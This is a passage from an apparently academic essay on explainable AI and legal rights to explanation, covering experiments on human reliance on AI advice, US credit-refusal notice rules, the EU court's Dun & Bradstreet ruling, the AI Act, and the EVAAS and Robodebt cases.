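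Two models whose accuracy differs by one percentage point can also disagree about many more than one percent of cases. Among 10,000 applicants, the two models might disagree about 500, with the network right about 300 of them and the readable model right about 200. The bank could let the readable model decide the other 9,500 cases and send these 500 to a loan officer. If she got more than 300 right, the bank would make fewer mistakes than with the network alone, and every applicant would have either a readable score or a person to question.

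All this assumes that the gap in accuracy is real. In a test on 500 applications, a gap of one percentage point is a difference of five applications, which could easily be due to chance.

### Whether a less accurate system can help patients more

Hatherley and colleagues argue that a less accurate medical AI system may lead to better health if doctors can interpret it. A diagnosis helps a patient only if someone acts on it, and experts often reject a program's advice, particularly if they have seen the program make a mistake or find it opaque. Some doctors don't want maximum accuracy. One told researchers that a program for pathologists only had to point out suspicious areas, since a pathologist would examine them anyway.

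Suppose doctors alone diagnose 80% of cases correctly. An opaque program is right 90% of the time, but doctors follow it in only 50% of cases. A readable program is right 87% of the time, and doctors follow it in 90% of cases. If whether they follow a program is unrelated to whether it is right, they will correctly diagnose about 850 of 1,000 patients with the opaque program and 863 with the readable one.

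These results depend on how doctors behave. If the hospital persuaded them to follow the opaque program as often as the readable one, the result would be 890 correct diagnoses. If they rejected the opaque program's advice mainly when it was wrong, the number could be higher still. And if plausible explanations led doctors to accept the readable program's errors, its advantage could disappear. Experiments are needed to find out whether explanations help people tell good advice from bad.

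Hatherley and colleagues go further, arguing that a widespread preference for interpretable systems can justify building them even if the preference is a prejudice, since a program that doctors ignore helps nobody. This may be sound advice for a company that needs to sell its product soon, but it is a weaker principle for regulators, who could require training or trials instead of accepting the prejudice. Patients may not share the preference either. In a study with citizens' juries, participants were less inclined to put interpretability above accuracy in healthcare than in other settings.

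The natural reply is that someone has to show the benefit case by case, with the actual program, doctors and patients. Hatherley and colleagues can accept this, because they reject only a blanket preference for accuracy and agree that opaque systems could do much good. They add that there is so far little evidence that even the most accurate medical programs improve health. Grote prefers interpretable models but says that their clinical benefit has not been demonstrated either.

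When neither side has evidence on whether an interpretable model can match an opaque one's accuracy, a regulator has to decide who must produce it. Rudin would bar opaque models from high-stakes decisions unless their users demonstrate that no interpretable model is as accurate. Nobody could meet this condition if it were taken literally, because there is always another interpretable model to try. A workable version would require a bank or hospital to try seriously to build an interpretable model, test it on the same cases as the opaque one, and publish the difference in errors for each group of people affected.

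## Experiments on whether explanations help people decide

A loan officer who gets advice from a model must decide whether to follow it on each application. Researchers call her reliance appropriate if she follows the model when it is right and overrules it when it is wrong. Critics of explanation requirements say that explanations don't help her do this, even when the bank can provide them.

Counting the officer's correct decisions won't show whether the critics are right. Suppose the model gives good advice on 75 of 100 applications and bad advice on the other 25, and the officer follows 60% of each. She follows 45 pieces of good advice and overrules 10 pieces of bad advice, so she decides 55 applications correctly. Then the bank adds explanations, and she gets 65 right. She may still follow 45 pieces of good advice but now overrule 20 pieces of bad advice, in which case the explanations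 have helped her tell good advice from bad. Or she may now follow 80% of all the advice, good or bad, which also gives 65 correct decisions (60 + 5) but means she catches only half as many of the model's mistakes as before. A bank might be happy with either result, but an applicant whom the model has wrongly refused is worse off in the second case.

### Averages over hundreds of experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. They used AI agents to find the papers and extract the figures. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations on average. In the smaller set of experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever performed better alone, the people or the AI. The gain over people alone was larger where the AI gave an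 explanation (p = 0.002).

This is encouraging for explanations, but only weak evidence that they caused the larger gain. The experiments with explanations may have differed from the others in their tasks or participants. Vaccaro and her co-authors tested many such factors without correcting for the number of comparisons, and they treat the results as ideas for further experiments. People might also have gained more because the explanations persuaded them to follow the AI more often, as in the second version of the loan officer's improvement.

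Two years earlier, the same three researchers had found no significant effect of explanations in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which covered 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. In one set of these, the AI was 73% accurate at two tasks. People were 55% accurate at spotting fake hotel reviews on their own and 69% accurate with the AI's help, so they would have done better to let it decide. People were 81% accurate at identifying birds on their own and 90% accurate with its help, which was better than either alone. A plausible reason is that people who know more about a task are also better at judging when to trust advice about it. *Explain To Decide* (2023) describes a still earlier synthesis of 44 studies, which found no significant difference between AI output with explanations and AI output alone.

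Averages like these may reflect how researchers set up their experiments. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the papers behind the 2024 synthesis. In the typical study, people made about 30 decisions in one sitting, without practice, and never learned which were correct. When participants saw explanations but not the correct answers, they and the AI together did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. When they saw both, the combination did 0.3 standard deviations better, though the range of uncertainty includes zero. Only 10 of the 74 papers included a condition with feedback, and none randomly varied whether people received it, so something else about those papers may explain the difference.

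If feedback does matter, lending is a hard case. A loan officer may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and she gets no feedback on applicants she refuses. A radiologist whose patients later have biopsies gets much better feedback, so results from one profession may not carry over to the other.

### Explanations as persuasion

Several recent experiments randomly assigned people to see explanations or not, and analyzed good and bad advice separately. In one, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged the prices of used cars with help from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Some saw only the AI's overall verdict. Others also saw a written explanation, or separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the technical specifications, or both.

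The explanations made people more accurate, but Mishra and colleagues attribute this to people following the AI more often, whether or not it was right. The separate verdicts had a similar effect. When the verdicts agreed, people took this as a sign that the AI was correct, although the experimenters had arranged for it to be right just as often when the verdicts disagreed. People took no notice of disagreement between the verdicts.

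Written answers from language models can persuade in the same way. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a large preregistered experiment from *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), in which explanations alone made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the answers cited sources or the explanation contradicted itself, both of which gave them something to check.

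Explanations may also help a person resist wrong advice in one way while making them more likely to accept it in another. In *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026), Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues had 200 people classify prices with an AI's help and showed some of them how much each feature had contributed to its recommendation. People who found the AI more transparent were less likely to abandon a correct judgement for wrong advice. But they also thought the AI more competent and held it more responsible for the result, and both attitudes were associated with accepting more wrong advice. The experimenters randomised only the explanations and measured trust and responsibility by asking participants, so it is less certain that these attitudes caused the errors.

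### Clinicians and a biased model

Most of these participants were members of the public doing an unfamiliar task for a small payment. Explanations might help doctors more, because doctors can use their medical knowledge to judge a model's reasons.

In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and co-authors tested whether explanations helped 457 American clinicians, who read case descriptions and looked at chest X-rays to decide why a patient couldn't breathe properly. On their own, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. A good model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 if it came with heat maps of the X-ray to explain its diagnosis. Then the experimenters showed them a deliberately biased model, such as one that diagnosed pneumonia because of a patient's age. Accuracy fell by 11.3 points without heat maps and by 9.1 with them, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

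This study is harder to dismiss than the experiments on used cars, because heat maps are supposed to help when a model responds to the wrong thing and a trained person could notice. But a heat map shows only which parts of an image the model responded to, so a clinician who sees the lungs highlighted can't tell that the model also relied on the patient's age. The study is therefore strong evidence against relying on heat maps as a safeguard, but weaker evidence against an explanation that said "age over 80" in words.

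Also in 2023, Myura Nagendran and co-authors asked intensive-care doctors to choose drug doses for hypothetical patients. An AI's recommendation changed what they prescribed, but adding an explanation had no further effect. The doctors' opinions of how useful the explanations were didn't match how much the explanations influenced them. Because the experiment didn't measure whether the doses were right, it can't show whether the doctors relied on the AI appropriately.

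People can also give an AI's advice too little weight. Buijsman uses an experiment by Max Schemmer and co-authors to show that accurate advice isn't enough to improve decisions. Participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive, then saw the answer of an AI that was 86% accurate and could change their minds. By his account, the control group was right 55.5% of the time before seeing the AI's answers and 53.9% afterwards, because people kept their first answer in 72% of the cases where the AI disagreed with them.

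Stubbornness can't be the whole reason. If people had switched at random in the other 28% of disagreements, their accuracy should have risen by about 8.5 points (0.28 × 30.5), unless the AI did worse than 86% on the reviews they happened to see. The control group also had no explanations. Mishra and colleagues report that in the same research, people who were shown which features mattered accepted more of the correct advice without overruling less of the wrong advice. So the experiment that Buijsman cites for the failure of accuracy contains one of the better results for explanations.

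Accurate advice can also make people careless. Buijsman describes a study in which 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates. Recruiters with an 85% accurate AI did worse and spent less time on the task than those with a 75% accurate one.

### Advice that is easier to check

People may reasonably skip checking a model's advice if checking takes as long as doing the task themselves. Helena Vasconcelos and co-authors tested this idea in 2023 with mazes. People saw an AI's answer about which exit a maze led to, and some also saw the route drawn on the maze. Checking whether a route goes through a wall is much quicker than solving a large maze. In difficult mazes, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw only the AI's choice. In easy mazes, where they could find the exit quickly anyway, the route made little difference.

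Buijsman groups this with a 2025 study by Sander de Jong and co-authors, which also designed explanations to suit the task and reduced overreliance. He adds an experiment by Nicolas Spatola in which a chatbot helped people with reasoning puzzles. People who received answers without explanations relied on the chatbot more, even after its accuracy dropped. Those who had relied on it most while it was accurate did worst overall.

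A route drawn through a maze proves whether the answer is right, but most important decisions can't be checked this way. An explanation of a credit score can't prove that an applicant would have defaulted, but a loan officer can check parts of it. If the model rejected someone because of two missed payments, she can look at the file and find that the bank recorded one of them twice. It is harder for her to check whether two missed payments should count so heavily. Explanations that make checking easier will therefore probably help more with errors of fact than with errors of judgement.

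*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* describes an experiment on three other ways to discourage blind acceptance of AI advice: a standing warning, highlighting where the AI was uncertain, and hinting at its answer without stating it. The 400 participants answered law-school admission questions and estimated quantities in pictures. Each method reduced overreliance in at least some conditions, but the methods generally did not make people better at judging when to rely on the AI, presumably because people also rejected more good advice.

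### Two readings of the null results

Critics of explanation requirements conclude from these experiments that the usual explanations, when institutions provide them, mostly don't improve people's decisions. Buijsman replies that participants in some of the experiments never came to understand the model, since they were no better at predicting its answers, so their decisions are weak evidence about how much understanding helps.

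Both readings could be right, since understanding might be valuable even though the usual explanations don't produce it. In the short run, the critics' reading matters more to legislators, who can only require explanations that somebody can give, while Buijsman's matters more to anyone deciding whether to look for better explanations.

In an older set of experiments, published in 2021 by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and co-authors, 3,800 people estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a simple model, whose workings only some of them could see. People who saw a model with few inputs and visible weights were better at predicting its answers, so by Buijsman's measure they understood it better. Yet they didn't follow it more closely, and those who saw the workings were worse at noticing when it made a large mistake, apparently because they had too much information to attend to. This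 is a serious difficulty for the view that understanding a model helps people rely on it more appropriately, but it doesn't refute that view, since someone can learn to apply a formula without grasping when it will go wrong.

A third possibility is that in some experiments explanations could not have improved people's decisions. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, note that a program computes an explanation from the case and the model's answer, so a perfect reasoner who already had both would learn nothing more from it about the right decision. Explanations can only help people who don't make full use of the information they have. Before running a trial, researchers can estimate the gap between how well people decide on their own and how well an ideal reasoner would decide with the same information, and then how much of that gap an explanation could close.

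Guo and colleagues applied this to two earlier experiments. In one, people judged whether product reviews were positive or negative. Their own judgements already contained nearly all the information that most of the explanations could have provided, so there was little room for improvement, and the measured effects ranged from a loss of two percentage points to a gain of one. In the other, from *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), online workers tried to detect fake reviews of Chicago hotels. People are bad at this, so there was a lot of room for improvement, and heat maps of the important words raised accuracy by 10 points.

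Heat maps that highlighted words at random also raised it, by 7 points. The 95% confidence intervals overlap (7 to 13 points for the real heat maps, 3 to 10 for the random ones), so the real heat maps may have been no better than the random ones. The random heat maps can't have helped by giving a faithful account of the model. Perhaps the coloured words made people read more carefully, or made the system look impressive enough to follow.

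To separate the critics' reading from Buijsman's, an experiment would have to change how well people understand a model and keep everything else the same. Researchers could randomly divide loan officers into four groups:

- officers who see only the model's advice
- officers who also see a standard feature attribution
- officers who see the attribution and practise predicting the model's answers, with corrections, until most of them can do it
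- officers who see the attribution and spend the same time practising on loan applications, without learning anything about the model.

All four groups would then decide the same new applications. On some of them, the model would make mistakes that someone who understood it could foresee, such as treating seasonal income as unstable. The researchers would fix the test of understanding in advance, so that nobody could later dismiss a group's bad decisions by saying it hadn't understood the model. They would also count everyone in the third group, including officers who never learned to predict the model, because dropping them would leave a group of unusually able people.

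If the third group predicted the model better than the fourth but caught no more of its mistakes, that would count against Buijsman's reading, at least for this kind of task. If the third group caught more, the critics would be wrong to infer from the earlier failures that understanding is useless. If officers could not learn to predict a large network however much they practiced, Buijsman could still claim that understanding is valuable, but the critics would have the better argument about what to require.

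### Loan officers who prefer not to know

People may also avoid an explanation because they expect it to affect them. In Chan (2026), *Preference for Explainable AI*, online participants acted as loan officers for a private American lender and helped allocate real $10,000 loans. They could choose whether to see an AI's prediction of who would repay and whether to see an explanation of it. When the explanation showed that the AI had penalised applicants for being female or non-White, participants were more likely to override the recommendation that would have made the most money. Altiorem's summary of the research, *Preference for explainable AI*, reports a shift of 7.4 percentage points towards treating the applicants equally.

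The explanations changed decisions, and some participants seem to have foreseen this. One group received a fixed bonus of half a dollar, while another earned a dollar only if the borrower repaid. The second group asked for predictions more often than the first but was 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanation. This avoidance faded when the explanation appeared to be purely financial or when the demographic details were hidden.

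In a further experiment, participants misjudged when an explanation would be useful. After receiving private information that made the explanation more valuable, they offered about a quarter less for it. A short tutorial raised their offers by about the same proportion.

These results weaken an argument critics might otherwise make, that explanations must be useless to banks and their staff if they rarely ask for them. They may also rarely ask because explanations are inconvenient. If a loan officer is reluctant to learn that the model penalises women, someone else has a reason to find out.

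### What refused applicants want

All these experiments concern people who use a model's advice. There is very little evidence about people in the position of the woman whom the bank refused, who wants to know whether she should appeal and what to do before she applies again, and most of that evidence concerns what they say they want.

In *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020), people said that explanations would help them detect errors, expose discrimination and feel that an institution respected them, though some thought explanations unnecessary. *Directive Explanations for Actionable Explainability in Machine Learning Applications* (2021) had 54 people rank types of explanation for loans that a bank had granted or refused, and their rankings varied a good deal from case to case. *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms* (2021) found that for approved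 loans, people preferred a ranking of the important factors to a counterfactual. For refusals, where a counterfactual should be most useful, they had no clear preference among the three formats tested. These respondents were judging what a hypothetical consumer would like, and people who had been refused a loan themselves might answer differently.

Preferences are also a poor guide to usefulness. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), adding text written by a language model to charts of a model's reasoning raised people's ratings of their own understanding by 0.35 points on a five-point scale, and their trust by 0.26 points. A bank that chose explanations by such ratings might choose the most reassuring ones, even if others were more useful.

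*What Type of Explanation Do Rejected Job Applicants Want?* (2022) reports that rejected applicants strongly wanted explanations, but only a quarter would have paid more than 20 Australian dollars for their ideal one. An explanation that took a bank employee half an hour, at $60 an hour, would cost $30 to provide. If the amount applicants would pay measured the benefit of an explanation, most would gain less from it than it cost.

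There are good reasons not to read them that way. The question was hypothetical, and people who have just failed to get a job may have little to spend. They may also object to paying for something they think the employer owes them, just as few people would pay much for the right to vote. One respondent who offered 10 dollars wrote that recruiters should give jobseekers "the courtesy of replying".

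In *Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors* (2021), people playing a game paid an average of 1.77 coins in game currency for an AI's financial advice when it came with explanations and 1.01 when it didn't. But they were buying advice they could ignore, and an applicant can't shop around for a refusal with a better explanation.

Vredenburgh's argument from informed self-advocacy depends on what applicants do with an explanation, but none of these studies followed them to find out. A lender could test this fairly cheaply by randomly giving refused applicants a bare refusal, a list of the main factors, or a counterfactual, and offering some people in each group a free adviser. In a simulated version, researchers could plant mistakes in some files and see who appealed. A good explanation would lead more people with a mistake in their file to appeal, without increasing appeals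 from everyone else. In a real version, the lender would wait a year and count how many applicants had reapplied, how many had succeeded, and how many had followed the advice and been refused again.

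## What courts and lending rules have required and received

Since 1976, American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit, but no experimental trial has yet tested what applicants do with those reasons. Vredenburgh cites such duties as evidence that institutions can manage the burden of a right to explanation, so it matters how much the duties require.

### Four reasons on a form

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which fills in the details, require a lender to give the specific, principal reasons for a refusal. Telling an applicant that she did not reach the qualifying score isn't enough. The lender can send the reasons with the refusal. Alternatively, according to America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, it can tell the applicant that she has 60 days to ask for them, and then answer within 30 days if she does. This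 is cheaper if few people ask.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the regulation, publishes an official commentary on it. In CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the agency describes two acceptable ways of getting reasons out of a credit score. Both compare the applicant's points on each factor with an average. Suppose a scorecard has three factors and a pass mark of 60:

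| Factor | Applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 18 | 22 | 34 |
| Payment history | 17 | 27 | 28 |
| Length of residence | 10 | 12 | 13 |
| Total | 45 | 61 | 75 |

Compared with people who barely passed, the applicant is 10 points behind on payment history and 4 behind on income, so the main reason is payment history. Compared with all applicants, she is 16 behind on income and 11 behind on payment history, so the main reason is income. The lender may use either method. A lender that uses three factors could list them all, but the CFPB thinks more than four reasons are unlikely to help anyone, and with 200 inputs the two methods could produce quite different lists of four.

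These gaps are feature attributions. On a scorecard they are the same size as the Shapley values for the same comparison group, and lenders were calculating them long before SHAP existed. A neural network has no separate points for each factor, so its owner needs a method like SHAP to produce attributions, and then faces all the problems that Bilodeau and colleagues found. The CFPB also accepts any method whose results are "substantially similar" to those of the two it describes. It's hard to say what that standard means for a network, since neither method can be applied to one directly.

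The reasons a lender gives have to be factors it actually scored, and it can't leave out a principal one. ABA Banking Journal's *Compliance question of the month* (2026) discusses a bank that refused a mortgage to a non-permanent resident with good credit and sufficient income because it couldn't tell whether the income would continue. The bank asked whether it should write "insufficient income" or "immigration status". The answer was neither, because neither was the actual reason. The bank could write that it was unable to determine whether the income would continue.

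But a lender doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can write "length of residence" without adding that hers was too short. If the age of her car was a reason, it must write "age of automobile", even if she can't see what her car has to do with repaying a loan. So an applicant who would have passed with one fewer missed payment may learn only that her payment history was a problem. Such reasons fall well short of the normative and causal explanations that Vredenburgh wants.

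The same duty applies when people refuse credit. If a loan officer decides without a score, the reasons given must relate to the factors in the file that she actually reviewed. American credit law therefore formally avoids the double standard that Zerilli and his co-authors complain of, though in practice it's much easier to check which factors a model scored than which ones an officer had in mind.

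Congress also hoped that the duty to explain would change how lenders behave before they refuse anyone. The CFPB's *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022) quotes court rulings that say lenders who know they must explain their decisions will be less inclined to discriminate. Any such effect would occur even when applicants throw the notice away, so experiments on how people use explanations wouldn't measure it. The effect is probably stronger when a loan officer makes the decision than when a neural network does, because the network doesn't anticipate having to explain itself, although the people who choose its inputs might.

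### Whether a complex model is an excuse

The CFPB's 2022 circular, which states how the agency reads the law, directly addresses the claim that some models are too complex to explain. The agency concluded that a lender can't use a complex algorithm that prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons, and that failing to understand its own model is no defence. A footnote adds that post-hoc explanations only approximate the model, so the lender must be able to validate them, which may not be possible for less interpretable models.

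The agency's reading reverses the critics' usual objection, because it keeps the requirement as it is and makes the lender find another model. That is legally coherent, but it means that what the lender loses by complying depends on how good the other model is.

In a second circular, CFPB (2023) said that lenders that use AI may not rely on the reasons listed on the agency's sample forms when those reasons don't fit. According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Calls for Increased Specificity and Accuracy on Reasons for Credit Denials* (2023), the agency was thinking partly of data from consumer surveillance, which may have no intuitive connection with repayment. A lender has to name such a factor even if it will surprise the applicant.

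The agency withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents, in a notice in the Federal Register (2025). It wanted to keep guidance only where it was necessary and reduced the burden on businesses, but it described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final". The law firm Morgan Lewis still listed both as withdrawn in April 2026 in its *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining*. Liput (2026), in *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, reports that the agency issued a "Circular 2026-03" in May with much the same content as the 2022 circular. No official source confirms this, and the number may be a mistake for 2022-03.

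The withdrawal didn't remove lenders' duty to give specific reasons. That duty is in the Act and the regulation, and the instruction not to tick the closest reason on a form is in an appendix to the regulation. CFPB's *About Consumer Financial Protection Circulars* explains that circulars impose no legal requirements on lenders. The National Consumer Law Center observes that the withdrawal notice, CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), doesn't dispute the content of any of the documents. The CFPB does complain in the notice that many of them went beyond the law, but it doesn't accuse these two in particular. A lender that pleaded complexity in court today would still need support in the regulation, which mentions no such exception.

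A federal agency is now less likely to check whether lenders comply. In the same notice, the CFPB announced that it was cutting its enforcement back to what statutes require. In April 2026 it rewrote parts of Regulation B. National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* lists three core changes, none of them to the duty to give reasons. Under one of the changes, a policy that looks neutral but harms one group more no longer violates the regulation for that reason alone. Krishnan and Taylor both suggested that regulators could look at outcomes instead of explanations. That substitute is now much weaker in federal credit law, so refused applicants have more need of the reasons.

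Some states are adding their own duties. National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* describes a law, due to take effect in January 2027, that requires companies to make further disclosures within 30 days of an adverse automated decision. Lenders can use their federal notices if these also meet the state's requirements. Consumers can ask for a human review where this is commercially reasonable, and a company that refuses because of cost must support its refusal with specific evidence. A federal court order is delaying enforcement for now.

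### Testing the tools that lenders buy

Lenders with complex models often buy software to produce the reasons they give for their decisions. Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, tested some of this software for FinRegLab, a non-profit research group that worked with researchers at Stanford. Seven companies ran their tools on the same set of lending models, and the researchers also ran several open-source tools. These shared models included a logistic regression, a small neural network with few inputs, a boosted-tree model, and a larger neural network with hundreds of inputs. Four of the companies also supplied their own models. All the models were trained on one credit bureau's records of a representative sample of Americans from 2009 to 2017.

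The researchers asked three things about each tool:

- Fidelity: does it reliably pick out the inputs that relate to the model's decision?
- Consistency: do different tools pick out the same inputs?
- Usability: does the information help somebody do something, such as improve an applicant's chance of approval?

They applied these tests to refusal notices, checks for discrimination and the management of risk when economic conditions change. In all three areas, some tools identified relevant information about how the models behaved. No tool did best in every area or on every task, so the results depend a good deal on how a lender chooses, sets up and monitors its software. FinRegLab concludes in its *Fact Sheet* that the tools "hold promise" and that guidance from regulators could make their use more consistent.

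This study is better evidence about loan applicants than the research on language models or used cars, because it used the kinds of models and credit records that lenders use. It counts against the claim that nobody can say anything reliable about why a complex lending model refuses people. It doesn't show that the notices lenders send are accurate, since a lender can buy a poor tool or set up a good one badly. Companies that volunteer their software for testing may also have better software than those that don't. The study predates the pre-trained networks that now rank highest for accuracy. The researchers worked from records, so they couldn't see what applicants do with the reasons they receive.

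### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. For years it was unclear how much explanation this required. One of the regulation's introductory recitals mentions a right to an explanation of the decision reached, but recitals don't create binding duties, and the article on automated decisions doesn't repeat the phrase.

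The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) settled much of this in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing ten euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit-scoring firm Dun & Bradstreet found that she wasn't creditworthy enough. When she asked how the firm had reached this result, it told her little more than that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting", and claimed that anything further was a trade secret.

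An Austrian court held in October 2019 that the firm hadn't told CK enough. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the firm had complied, although it had told her nothing new. She went to court again. The Vienna court saw signs that the firm's information was inaccurate as well as insufficient, since the score it had disclosed to her suggested very good credit. A court-appointed expert thought she needed at least the data used, the mathematical formula, the value the firm gave her on each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. He also thought the firm should list scores it had calculated by the same rule over a year, so that she could check this information.

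The Court of Justice instead required the firm to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, however complex the calculation (the passage is quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*). Giving her only a complex formula or a detailed description of every step isn't enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which is roughly a counterfactual explanation, but left that for the Vienna court to decide. The explanation is meant to let her understand and challenge the decision, according to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025).

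The ruling rejects the demand that critics most often call impossible, a full account of the calculation. Its requirement to describe the procedure "actually" applied may be harder to satisfy. A surrogate scorecard that agrees with a network on 95% of applications describes a procedure the lender didn't apply, and the court gave no figure for how close an approximation has to be. A counterfactual that the lender has checked on the network seems safer, though, as Sullivan points out, it may leave out the factor that mattered most.

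A firm that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret must show the material to a data-protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests on both sides, as MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) reports. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* describes this as a procedure held in private. The CJEU ruled that a member state can't decide the question in advance, as Austria had done with a law that generally denied people access to their data where this would compromise a business secret. Secrecy is now a weaker excuse for withholding an explanation, but the authority or court has to understand the material well enough to judge it, and the judgment doesn't provide the free experts Vredenburgh proposes.

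CK's case also shows how long it can take to get an explanation. More than five years passed between the Austrian ruling in her favour and the ruling in Luxembourg, and she still had to go back to court in Vienna. By Schliesser's definition of opacity, which takes account of time, the credit score remained opaque to her throughout, for legal rather than mathematical reasons. The next applicant should have an easier time, because courts across the EU can now follow the Luxembourg ruling.

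### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR right mainly covers fully automated decisions, but the court has read this broadly. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that since a 2023 ruling on the German credit bureau SCHUFA, producing a score can itself count as the automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A bank whose officers actually weigh the score against other evidence may still fall outside the rule.

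Article 86 of the EU's AI Act partly fills this gap. It applies to decisions based on the output of a system that the Act lists as high-risk, even if a person makes the final decision. The list includes most systems that assess people's creditworthiness. Someone significantly affected who thinks the decision harms her health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The article applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. An explanation of the system's role goes beyond an American notice because it covers how the bank used the score as well as what went into it.

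It's less clear whether anyone can rely on Article 86 yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026 an amending law postponed the duties for high-risk systems of this kind to 2 December 2027. Those duties are in Chapter III and Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on a literal reading the right has applied since August. But the rule that determines which systems are high-risk is also in Chapter III, so a bank could argue that until that rule applies, no credit model is high-risk and nobody has a right under Article 86. An applicant would be unwise to depend on the right until a court decides.

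### Scores that nobody could check

The courts have also seen what happens when institutions explain too little, and two of the best-known cases involved nothing like a deep network.

The Houston school district used EVAAS, a statistical model from the software company SAS, to estimate how much each teacher had added to pupils' test results. The model compared pupils' actual progress with the progress it had predicted. Teachers with low scores could lose their jobs. SAS kept the details of the program secret, and the district didn't check the scores itself. An expert for the teachers' union got limited access to the code during the lawsuit but couldn't reproduce the scores. The district had also told teachers that it wouldn't correct a mistake in one score after the analysis was complete, because that would mean paying for a new analysis of the whole district and might change other teachers'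 scores.

In 2017 a federal judge refused to dismiss the teachers' claim that this denied them due process, because they had no meaningful way to check their scores. He rejected their separate claim that it was irrational for the district to use the scores at all. That second ruling could give reliabilists some support, since it allowed the district to defend an imperfect measure as reasonable. But evidence that the measure worked on average couldn't show a teacher whether her own score was correct. The case settled later that year. The district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores that couldn't be verified, and paid $237,000 towards the union's legal costs.

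An American-style list of reasons wouldn't have helped these teachers much. "Your pupils' progress in maths" could be the true principal reason for a low score without revealing that someone had entered the wrong pupils. The teachers needed their data, the method and somebody willing to rerun it. The judge didn't think SAS would have to publish its code, though. He reasoned that if a public body can't use a secret formula fairly, it can stop using the formula, which can then remain secret.

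### The averaging error in Australia's welfare debts

From 2016 to 2019, the Australian government used an automated scheme, known as Robodebt, to find people who had supposedly been overpaid benefits. It compared the income people reported to the welfare agency every fortnight with the yearly income on their tax records. If the figures didn't match and the person couldn't supply other evidence, the system spread the yearly income evenly over the period.

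Someone might have earned A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights and nothing in the other 13, when she was out of work and claimed benefits. The system would have divided her A$26,000 total by 26 and treated her as earning A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing.

Suppose the benefit was A$550 a fortnight and fell by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. Someone earning A$1,000 a fortnight would lose 0.5 × 900 = A$450 and be entitled to only A$100. Over 13 fortnights, the system would calculate that the government had overpaid her by 13 × 450 = A$5,850. She had reported her income correctly and owed nothing. The calculation is right only for people whose income is the same every fortnight, but people who move in and out of work are the most likely to need benefits.

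Anyone could understand this system in a minute, but it was opaque to the people it affected because the letters they received didn't make the method clear. They had to disprove the debt themselves, often with payslips from years before. For most of them, "We assumed that you earned the same amount every fortnight" would have been enough explanation. Vredenburgh rightly uses the scheme as an example of an error that general knowledge of the rules can expose.

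Even for a system this simple, other kinds of accurate explanation would not have shown that the rule was wrong. A list of principal reasons would have read "income". A counterfactual explanation could have been that she would have had a smaller debt with A$15,000 less yearly income, but this would have suggested that she had earned too much, when the fault lay in the division. To see that the rule was wrong, she needed the rule itself and the reasons for applying it to her, which Vredenburgh calls a normative explanation.

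Successful appeals didn't stop the scheme either. From 2017, members of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals found that averaging couldn't by itself prove a debt. The government didn't challenge these decisions in a higher court, the tribunal didn't publish them, and the system kept sending letters. Each complaint corrected at most one debt, rather than improving the procedure over time as Buijsman hoped complaints would. The scheme ended only after the government conceded in the Federal Court, in November 2019, that a debt based on averaging alone wasn't valid. When the court approved a class-action settlement in 2021, it found that the government had wrongly claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it.

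The two cases suggest that in practice institutions withhold explanations they could easily give, so a court shouldn't start by believing an institution that says its model is too complex to explain. Critics of explanation requirements could rightly reply that neither case has much to do with their objection, which is to explaining complex models. The cases don't show that anyone can explain a deep network.

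### What half a century of notices proves

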